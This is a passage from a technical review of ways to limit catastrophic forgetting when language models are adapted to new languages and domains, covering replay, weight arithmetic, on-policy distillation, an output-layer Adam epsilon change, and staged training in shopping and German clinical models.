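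Replay also requires the model to have spare capacity for the new material. Earlier research puts a transformer's capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can store roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes. *Forgetting in Language Models* pretrained models of this size on either 20 or 17,000 tokens per parameter, then trained them on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. The one pretrained on 17,000 improved in Spanish only by losing some of its English, at every penalty setting tested.

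Makers of small public models often train them on a lot of text, up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run. This may leave the models little spare capacity. The three models in the InstructReplay experiments had enough to learn several thousand facts, but a developer who wants to add a whole language might reach the limit. When a model has enough capacity, replay shortens training by allowing a higher learning rate without the usual forgetting.

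### Adding and subtracting weights

Two models with the same architecture and a common origin can be combined by arithmetic on their weights. Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, used this to teach Llama 3.1 8B new languages with no old data. If $\theta$ is the original model and $\phi$ the same model after training on a new language, every point on the line between them is also a usable set of weights:

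$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta + \lambda(\phi-\theta).$$

The result is the original model when $\lambda$ is 0 and the fully adapted model when $\lambda$ is 1. Owodunni and Kumar tested values in between on a model trained first on Galician and then on Swahili. They evaluated it on XNLI, where the model must identify how two sentences are related, as in SNLI.

| $\lambda$ | Swahili | Galician | English |
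|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.7% | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| 0.5 | 43.9% | 52.0% | 54.7% |
| 1 | 45.3% | 37.2% | 48.2% |

Applying half of the change in weights gave most of the improvement in Swahili and caused little of the forgetting. But averaging separately trained Galician and Swahili models removed almost all of the gain on a Swahili test of choosing the right ending for a story. The averaged model scored 56.5%, compared with 63.7% for the Swahili model and 55.9% for the original.

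Their training method, LayRA (layer-selective LoRA), also restricts which layers can change. Earlier studies suggested that multilingual models process the input language in their first layers, use mostly English in the middle layers and switch back to the input language in the last ones. LayRA therefore applies rank-8 LoRA to the first ten layers and the last two, and freezes the layers in between. It also trains the input embeddings and the output layer. Each new language had about 1.2 billion tokens of text. The next table gives XNLI accuracy in the new language, followed by the average over six languages that Llama already supported.

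| Training | Galician / old languages | Swahili / old languages | Urdu / old languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 / 50.8 | 39.2 / 50.8 | 36.4 / 50.8 |
| Full training | 50.9 / 41.7 | 45.5 / 42.1 | 39.7 / 38.3 |
| LoRA on all layers | 54.0 / 48.6 | 47.7 / 48.8 | 42.7 / 46.0 |
| LayRA | 54.0 / 49.7 | 45.3 / 49.0 | 41.0 / 47.4 |

Both kinds of LoRA retained far more than full training. LayRA retained slightly more than ordinary LoRA but learned less Swahili and Urdu. Galician worked best, probably because Llama already supports Spanish and Portuguese. Urdu caused the most forgetting, even though it is closely related to Hindi, which Llama also supports. Owodunni and Kumar attribute this to Urdu's script, which Llama's tokeniser breaks into many small fragments. Qwen2.5, which supports the similar Arabic script, retained more after Urdu than after Swahili.

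All of this training started from the base version of Llama, before instruction tuning. To obtain a chat model, they added the change due to the new language to the public chat version:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{chat,\,new}} = \theta_{\mathrm{chat}} + \gamma(\theta_{\mathrm{new}}-\theta_{\mathrm{base}}).$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, this is the same as adding $\theta_{\mathrm{chat}}-\theta_{\mathrm{base}}$, the change from instruction tuning, to the language-trained model. Owodunni and Kumar set $\gamma$ to 0.7. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 after training on Swahili and 0.7 in the chat model. Its final value is 0.7 + 0.7 × (1.4 − 1.0) = 0.98. The calculation requires no further training and no instruction data in the new language.

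On XNLI, the combined model beat the original chat model in all three languages. On school mathematics it improved in Swahili and Urdu but declined in Galician, and on MMLU it declined in Urdu and Galician. It remained strong in English. The arithmetic depends on the two changes not interfering, which is evidently only partly true.

Racka could have tried the same approach, because Qwen3-4B has a public base version. Racka's new vocabulary would have been an obstacle, though, because the replaced tokens no longer match those in the original chat model.

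### Repair by the earlier model

A developer can also restore lost abilities after training on new material. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, and started from Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model. To limit forgetting, the team mixed the documents with replies that Qwen3-8B had written to public chat prompts. Replies from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved the model's original behaviour less well. When chat data made up at least 30% of the mixture, the model kept most of its ability to follow instructions, but no proportion preserved all of it. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still forgot.

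The team then added a stage of on-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The adapted model writes replies to general chat prompts, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token $y_t$. The reward for that token is

$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{student}}(y_t).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.6$, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher 0.4, the reward is about +0.7. On average, this minimises the reverse KL divergence between the two models. This stage does not use the documents.

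| Stage | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored four of the six points lost on following instructions and also raised the score on the documents. The teacher had never seen the documents, so it could not have supplied the answers. The team attributes the rise to better chat skills, which presumably helped the model use what it had learned.

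Training on saved replies could not achieve the same result. When the team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own replies, its ability to follow instructions fell at every practical learning rate. In theory, such data should leave the model unchanged, but any finite batch differs slightly from the model's distribution, so the first steps move the model a little. After that, the saved replies no longer come from the current model. On-policy distillation generates new replies as the student changes, while the teacher stays fixed. InstructReplay, which also relies on saved replies, lost 2.6 points on IFEval over its short training run.

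This is a single example with private documents. The table does not show whether distillation could repair the model trained only on documents, which had lost 40 points.

### Tokens that the new text rarely contains

When the new text is in another language, much of the forgetting may happen in one layer. A model's last layer contains a row of numbers for each token, its output embedding $w_t$. The model multiplies this row by its internal representation of the context, $h$, to get the token's score. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced forgetting to the rows for tokens that the new text seldom contains. With $p_t$ as the token's probability and $y$ as the correct token, the gradient for a row is

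$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=(p_t-\mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 if $t$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. In Korean training text, a common Korean token is sometimes correct and sometimes not, so training pushes its row in both directions. An English token that never appears in the text is never correct, so every step lowers its score slightly.

These pushes are tiny because the token's probability is already low. But Adam divides each gradient by its estimated usual size, $\sqrt{\hat v}$, plus a small constant $\epsilon$, so a tiny gradient that always points the same way produces a step of nearly full size. Over thousands of steps, the rows for English words drift far from where they started, and the model gets worse at English.

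The proposed remedy is to raise $\epsilon$ from its usual value of about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$, for the output layer only. This multiplies each step by roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat v}}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

For a rare token with $\sqrt{\hat v}$ at $5\times10^{-8}$, the factor falls from 0.83 to 0.0005, so the row is barely updated. For a frequent token with $\sqrt{\hat v}$ at $10^{-4}$, the factor is still one half. The developer does not need a list of rare tokens, and the change adds no computation.

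Han and colleagues tested this on eight models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on 40 million tokens of Korean. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and program code. In the seven stable settings, the change reduced forgetting by between 39.4% (from 1.137 to 0.689 in OLMo-2-1B) and 67.9% (from 0.629 to 0.202 in Qwen2.5-0.5B), without harming average learning of Korean. The smallest model collapsed at the learning rate that was otherwise best for it, and the change did not prevent this. In six runs of one 410-million-parameter model, the reduction in forgetting ranged from 4.6% to 46.6%, and the runs with the smallest reductions also learned less Korean.

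Before training, a developer can estimate the risk of forgetting from the share of positions in old text where the correct token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new corpus. For the 410-million-parameter model, this share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and the loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66, respectively. This share ranks different corpora for one model but does not predict how much that model will forget.

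When the new text uses familiar words, most of the forgetting happens elsewhere in the network. For instruction tuning in English, the larger $\epsilon$ removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, so an English-speaking hospital could expect little benefit from it. The larger $\epsilon$ can also be combined with replay. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1% replay alone removed 28% of the forgetting, the larger $\epsilon$ alone removed 70%, and both together removed 80%.

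LoRA normally leaves the output layer frozen, which accounts for much of its protection against forgetting here. When Han and colleagues trained that layer alongside LoRA in the Qwen model, forgetting increased 23-fold, and the larger $\epsilon$ removed 91% of it. Racka apparently trained its output layer too. Its corpus had plenty of English and German, but the layer's rows for tokens in Chinese and other scripts could have drifted, which might explain part of its drop on C-Eval.

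Han and colleagues also tried to move the drifted rows back after training, but their best edits reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. The rows had drifted partly in a shared direction and partly in individual ones. Removing the shared part left forgetting almost unchanged but damaged the model's Korean, because lowering the scores of English words had helped it predict Korean ones. Removing the individual parts made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse. Training had evidently adjusted these parts to preserve the model's English despite the shared drift. Editing the rows therefore removes either new learning or the compensation for the damage. This failure applies to direct edits of the weights. Further training, as in on-policy distillation, can still adjust the whole network together.

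The experiments measure only loss, so they do not show whether a larger $\epsilon$ would keep a chat model following instructions. The method also requires Adam or a similar optimiser.

### What each method needs

The choice depends largely on what the developer still has and can afford.

| Method | What the developer needs | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| InstructReplay | The original chat model and general prompts | Twice as many sequences in each training step |
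| Weight arithmetic | The base and chat versions, with matching architecture and vocabulary | Almost none |
| On-policy distillation | The original chat model and general prompts | A second training stage, in which the model writes new replies |
| Larger $\epsilon$ in the output layer | Nothing | None |

Anyone who downloads a chat model meets the first requirement, and the computation can be modest. InstructReplay took at most 2.2 GPU-hours per model in the biomedical experiments, compared with at least 4.8 for RAFT, and the same saved answers can be reused for every later subject. Weight arithmetic takes even less computation, but it is impossible if the maker released only the chat version. Using a larger $\epsilon$ takes so little effort that it is worth trying whenever the new text is in a different language or script, although the developer would still need another method to protect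 the model's behaviour as an assistant.

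## Shopping and clinical models trained in stages

An assistant usually goes through several rounds of training, and a later round can repair or worsen damage from an earlier one. Two projects from 2026 show how developers balance domain and task training across all these rounds. One built a shopping assistant for Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace, and the other adapted a set of models to German medicine. Both started from Qwen chat models, so they risked the losses that Osváth and colleagues found in the Hungarian models.

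### From Qwen3 to a shopping assistant

Shopping assistants commonly turn a request into keywords and pass them to a separate search engine. *ShopX* (2026) describes a model that can pick products directly, because every listing in a catalogue of about 1.2 billion has a code made of six special tokens. The first two tokens place the product among similar ones, and the other four add details such as style and appearance. Several listings can share a code. Each position has its own set of 8,192 possible tokens, so Qwen3 had to learn 49,152 new tokens.

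The main versions have 4 and 8 billion parameters and went through four stages.

| Stage | Training data | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the codes | 200 billion tokens matching codes to product descriptions | $1\times10^{-4}$ |
| Domain pretraining | 76 billion shopping tokens and 38 billion general ones | $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10 billion tokens, three quarters of them general | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
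| Distillation and reinforcement learning | 51,200 prompts, with 16 answers generated for each | $5\times10^{-7}$ |

The first stage trains only the numbers that represent the new tokens. The next two stages train the whole model.

In the domain stage, over half of the shopping tokens come from examples that match search queries, browsing histories or customer profiles to suitable products, which is already close to the assistant's job. The stage also replays general data, using substitutes because Qwen's training data is unpublished. This general data includes mathematics, code and 2.9 billion tokens of instructions, so the model continues to train on assistant tasks while it learns the catalogue.

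### Choosing the 2:1 ratio

The team chose the amount of replay by training the 4-billion-parameter model on a grid of amounts of shopping and general text, because a full set of runs at 8 billion parameters would have cost too much. The table compares four of these runs. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of cases in which the right product was among the model's 64 suggestions. The third measures how well the model found the relevant parts of a shopper's history. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and CMMLU tests knowledge in Chinese.

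| Training of the 4B model | Product from description | Next product | Relevant history | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only, no domain stage | 0.3 | 4.6 | 45.0 | 50.1 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| 70B shopping, 35B general | 3.6 | 6.5 | 57.0 | 46.9 | 69.1 | 66.4 |
| 70B shopping, 70B general | 3.3 | 6.8 | 58.4 | 46.2 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| 70B shopping, 70B general, no code stage | 2.4 | 6.3 | 53.5 | 46.9 | 69.7 | 66.4 |

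The domain stage improved all three shopping scores but lowered the average of the three general scores from 65.2 to 60.8. Doubling the amount of replayed general data raised that average only to 61.1. It also helped slightly with predicting the next product and finding relevant history, but made searching from descriptions worse. These differences are small enough to be noise, so the team chose the mixture that needed less compute, with two shopping tokens for every general one. The final run used slightly more of both kinds of token.

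In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, replayed text took the place of new text. The shopping model's training kept the amount of shopping text at 70 billion tokens, so extra replay added only computing time. Doubling the replay recovered so little that more of the same general text would probably not have removed the loss.

Skipping the code stage made the model worse at finding products. However, that stage also exposed the model to a lot of extra product text, so the comparison does not show whether the text needed its own stage.

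### Repairing the model with several teachers

After domain pretraining, the model learned its task formats through supervised fine-tuning. The last stage combined on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. The original Qwen3 was the teacher for general prompts, much as in the Thinking Machines experiment. A copy fine-tuned to predict product codes was the teacher for that skill, and a frozen copy of the fine-tuned assistant was the teacher for several remaining tasks. The team did not use rewards for predicting codes, because with so many products the model would rarely receive one.

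The next table shows how each addition affected an 8-billion-parameter model that used an older set of product codes. "Mixed answers" combine ordinary text with codes.

| Model | CMMLU | IFEval | Product from description | Profile facts | Ranking | Mixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 | 74.2 | 81.9 | 0.0 | 52.9 | 66.5 | 27.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 70.2 | 72.5 | 3.7 | 77.6 | 63.9 | 69.5 |
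| Distilled from the code specialist | 66.7 | 70.4 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 35.9 |
| Original Qwen3 added as a teacher | 74.5 | 77.5 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 57.4 | 77.0 |
| Fine-tuned assistant added as a teacher | 73.0 | 76.9 | 5.1 | 78.1 | 63.1 | 75.3 |
| All rewards added | 71.8 | 75.2 | 5.2 | 77.7 | 70.1 | 88.0 |

With the code specialist as its only teacher, the model almost completely stopped extracting facts from customer profiles. Adding the original Qwen3 as a teacher restored much of the model's general ability, but the extraction skill came back only when the fine-tuned assistant was added too. Distillation, like InstructReplay, mainly protects the behaviour that its prompts cover. The rewards then improved ranking and mixed answers but lowered each general test score by one or two points.

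The finished 8-billion-parameter assistant, with the newer codes, still scored lower than Qwen3 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Its score fell from 76.2 to 59.6, although domain pretraining had included 11 billion tokens of mathematics and code. The smaller model's score fell from 77.0 to 51.8. The larger model's IFEval score fell by only 3.5 points, its score on school mathematics hardly changed, and its programming score rose from 75.1 to 83.1.

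*ShopX* also compares the complete assistant with three agents that used the original Qwen3-8B and a search tool. The assistant was much better at handling references to products from earlier in a conversation, scoring 68.3 against 47.5 for the best agent. One agent was better at satisfying the shopper's basic request (72.2 against 69.2). A language model assigned these scores. Because the agents had no shopping training, the comparison supports the system as a whole but doesn't show how much the domain stage contributed.

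Staged training may not have one stopping point that is best for every benchmark. In *Staged Continual Adaptation of Multimodal Foundation Models for Japanese Financial Documents*, Kakimoto and Yanagisawa trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three phases, and it scored highest on each benchmark after a different phase.

### Eight German clinical models

Doll and colleagues adapted chat versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion) by training each model for one pass over 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. The team had built this corpus for an earlier study, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff et al., 2026). They used a language model to label about 260,000 documents as medical or not, then trained a small classifier on those labels to select 7.3 million documents from a much larger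 crawl.

The pipeline has no task stage after the medical text. To restore chat behaviour, the team merged each trained model with its original by spherical interpolation:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}}=\frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\mathrm{original}}+\frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\mathrm{trained}}.$$

Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the two sets of weights, and $t$ runs from 0 (the original) to 1 (the trained model). When the angle is small, the result is close to a weighted average. The value of $t$ varied between layers, and between the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer.

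Most studies of domain training use a single measure, usually loss or accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Doll and colleagues saved 18 copies of each model during training and tested every merged copy on both knowledge and text generation. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions from German medical exams. To test generation, they had each merged copy and its original model answer 216 medical requests, and GPT-5-mini picked the better answer or declared a tie.

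### Medical style before medical knowledge

To compare how quickly the two measures improved, the team fitted a curve to each model's scores:

$$y(x)=y_0+(A-y_0)\left(1-e^{-x/\tau}\right),\qquad c_{90}=\tau\ln 10.$$

The score starts at $y_0$ and approaches $A$ as the number of training tokens $x$ grows. A larger $\tau$ means slower improvement, and $c_{90}$ is the number of tokens needed for 90% of the total gain. The median $c_{90}$ was 1.7 billion tokens for preference rankings and 3.5 billion for multiple-choice knowledge. A model with a $c_{90}$ of 3.5 billion for knowledge has made only about two thirds of its total knowledge gain after 1.7 billion tokens.

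The difference is likely but not certain. Only six of the eight knowledge curves fitted well enough to use, and preferences levelled off first in five of those six models. The uncertainty ranges were wide, and a test of the paired differences gave $p = 0.06$.

Other measurements support the pattern. The team compared how often each token appeared in a model's answers before and after training, which requires no judge. These frequencies had made 90% of their total change after a median of 1.9 billion training tokens, close to the figure for preferences. When the judge scored qualities separately, scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factual accuracy kept improving, most visibly in the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Stopping training when the answers look good could therefore produce a model that uses medical language but has learned little medicine.

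Results were less favourable on HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors. Only Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 0.6B finished training with higher scores than their original versions. These two models also had the clearest gains in multiple-choice knowledge.

### General ability and the cost of the domain stage

The team checked for forgetting with German versions of five general benchmarks. The table gives the average over all five and the score on school mathematics (GSM8K) for the original model, the model after further training on medical text alone, and the model after merging.

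| Model | General average | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 26.4 → 26.0 → 27.2 | 4.3 → 0.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.2 → 40.1 → 41.8 | 31.6 → 24.7 → 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.2 → 49.6 → 50.9 | 44.5 → 40.7 → 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 → 62.3 → 63.5 | 48.0 → 62.8 → 65.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 30.3 → 29.8 → 33.2 | 9.4 → 5.1 → 18.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 45.0 → 45.2 → 48.8 | 34.7 → 32.3 → 47.5 |
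| Qwen3 4B | 60.3 → 59.7 → 62.4 | 71.2 → 57.9 → 72.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.1 → 66.5 → 67.1 | 78.8 → 72.0 → 76.2 |

The published average for the original Qwen2.5 3B is 41.8, but its five scores average 50.2, so this report uses 50.2. Every merged model had a higher average score than its original, and Doll and colleagues conclude that there was no catastrophic forgetting. Training on medical text alone lowered mathematics scores in seven of the eight models, and merging recovered most of the loss. The benchmarks do not test programming or following detailed instructions, where the Hungarian models lost the most, so the conclusion applies only to the abilities tested.

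The domain stage was most clearly worthwhile for Qwen2.5 7B. Its preference score against the unadapted 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 means the two are equal. Training took about 250 GPU-hours, so a hospital without the hardware for the larger model could reasonably choose the adapted smaller one. The stage was least worthwhile for Qwen3 8B, which used almost 2,000 GPU-hours on different chips, and whose answers then ranked slightly below those of the original.

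Small models improved more for the same amount of computation. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gain in preference per $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations fell from 63 percentage points for the smallest model to 5 for the largest. But the small models still performed far worse than the large ones. Doll and colleagues suggest training on 2 to 3 billion tokens for an appropriate medical style, and training a model with 3 to 7 billion parameters for longer if knowledge matters more. Where factual precision is essential, they recommend also letting the model look up medical sources.

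Their earlier study shows why a developer should measure both knowledge and writing. After training and merging, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 71.9% to 74.9% on medical questions, but the judge preferred the original model's written answers. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral also improved on the questions, but it mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12.

### Domain text before, after or alongside instructions

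Both projects trained on domain text after instruction tuning. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, gives the usual argument for the opposite order, that continued pretraining determines what a model knows and instruction tuning determines how it responds. The RoBERTa experiments also put domain text before task training, but they didn't test the reverse.

In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) trained the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B on the same recent news articles. They then turned the trained base model into a chat model by adding the difference between the original chat and base weights, as Owodunni and Kumar later did for new languages. The table shows results after training on a billion tokens of news. Strict scoring of GSM8K requires the answer to be in the expected format.

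| Llama 3 8B | Average of all scores | IFEval, strict | MMLU | GSM8K | GSM8K, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 62.9 | 35.3 | 63.8 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Chat model trained on news | 58.0 | 22.6 | 65.5 | 68.0 | 55.4 |
| Base model trained on news, chat difference added | 63.1 | 37.5 | 67.5 | 73.2 | 49.5 |

Training the base version preserved instruction-following much better, though the resulting model was worse at giving mathematical answers in the expected format. The paper recommends instruction tuning after continued pretraining, but this experiment replaced that stage with weight arithmetic. It also did not test what either model had learned from the news, so the results show only which route caused less forgetting.

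A test on technical documents showed an advantage on the new domain as well. In *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA corrections on about 17,000 Portuguese oil-drilling reports, using the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then applied the corrections from the base versions to the chat models. At every stage of training, both models answered drilling questions better with these transferred corrections than with corrections trained directly on the chat versions. At full strength, the directly trained corrections left the chat models worse than they had been before training on the reports.

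Even the transferred corrections worked best when the team scaled them down, as Owodunni and Kumar did with their language training. For Qwen, applying 30% of the correction instead of all of it raised the similarity between its answers and the reference answers from 68.8 to 71.9. For Llama, applying 40% raised it from 63.2 to 68.5. Fine-tuning on questions and answers helped more, with best scores of 75.7 for Qwen and 75.5 for Llama. Combining the two corrections raised Llama's best score to 76.0 but didn't improve Qwen's.

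The domain stage may help more than this suggests. The program combined the small LoRA matrices instead of the finished corrections, so the product also contained terms that mixed one correction's $B$ with the other's $A$. At the best setting for Llama, these unwanted terms had twice the weight of the drilling correction. The team also chose settings using the test questions, which somewhat inflates the best scores. In addition, an answer can be similar to the reference answer without being correct.

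The third option is to mix domain text and instructions. In *IKnow*, training all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model on plain domain text lowered its score on one set of questions from 34.7 to 0.2. Turning the text into instruction-style exercises kept the score between 35.5 and 36.8. LoRA training on the plain text raised it to 37.2, and on a second set of questions even full training on plain text did almost no harm. Training on plain text after instruction tuning is evidently risky, but the outcome also depends on the training method and the test.

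Several other projects favour mixing:

- Salesforce's *What is FINDAP?* reports serious forgetting of general ability when its researchers ran continued pretraining and instruction tuning one after the other. Ke, Ming and colleagues' *Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs* describes the resulting recipe, which trains on both together.
- *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024) added question-and-answer pairs to domain text. On almost all specialist tasks, Llama 3 8B learned more from this mixture than from plain text. Removing the domain material lowered the specialist scores, so general instructions alone could not explain the gain.
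- Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mix-CPT*, argue that a model memorises domain text inefficiently if it does not also learn how to use the knowledge.
- *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that models with 70 and 160 million parameters did better after fine-tuning if their code or mathematics training had included general text. They improved both in the new field and on general text.

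Developers who have both the base and chat versions of a model have good reason to train the base version and transfer the change to the chat version. If they have only the chat version, the evidence better supports mixing instructions into the domain text.

### Tested decisions and inherited ones

Both teams published more comparisons than most, but some important choices still came from precedent.

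| Decision | Basis |
|---|---|
| ShopX: a separate stage for product codes | Compared with skipping it, at 4 billion parameters |
| ShopX: two shopping tokens per general token | Tested at 4 billion parameters, then reused for larger models |
| ShopX: several teachers and rewards | Added in steps at 8 billion parameters, with older codes |
| ShopX: three quarters general data in fine-tuning | Compared only with specialised training on codes |
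| Clinical models: filtered medical text | Compared with unfiltered text in the earlier study |
| Clinical models: merging with the original | Compared with unmerged models at every size |
| Clinical models: the values of $t$ in merging | Taken from earlier work in materials science and used at every size |
| Both: starting from a chat model | No comparison with a base model |

The German team suspects that its merge settings contributed to the failure of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral, but did not try others. In their earlier study, Doll and colleagues started from chat models partly to follow BioMistral, an earlier medical model, and they acknowledge that studies disagree on the best order of training. The ShopX team relied on Qwen3's existing ability to use tools, which a base model would have lacked. But Qwen also publishes base versions, so both teams could have trained those on the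 domain text and transferred the resulting changes to the chat models.
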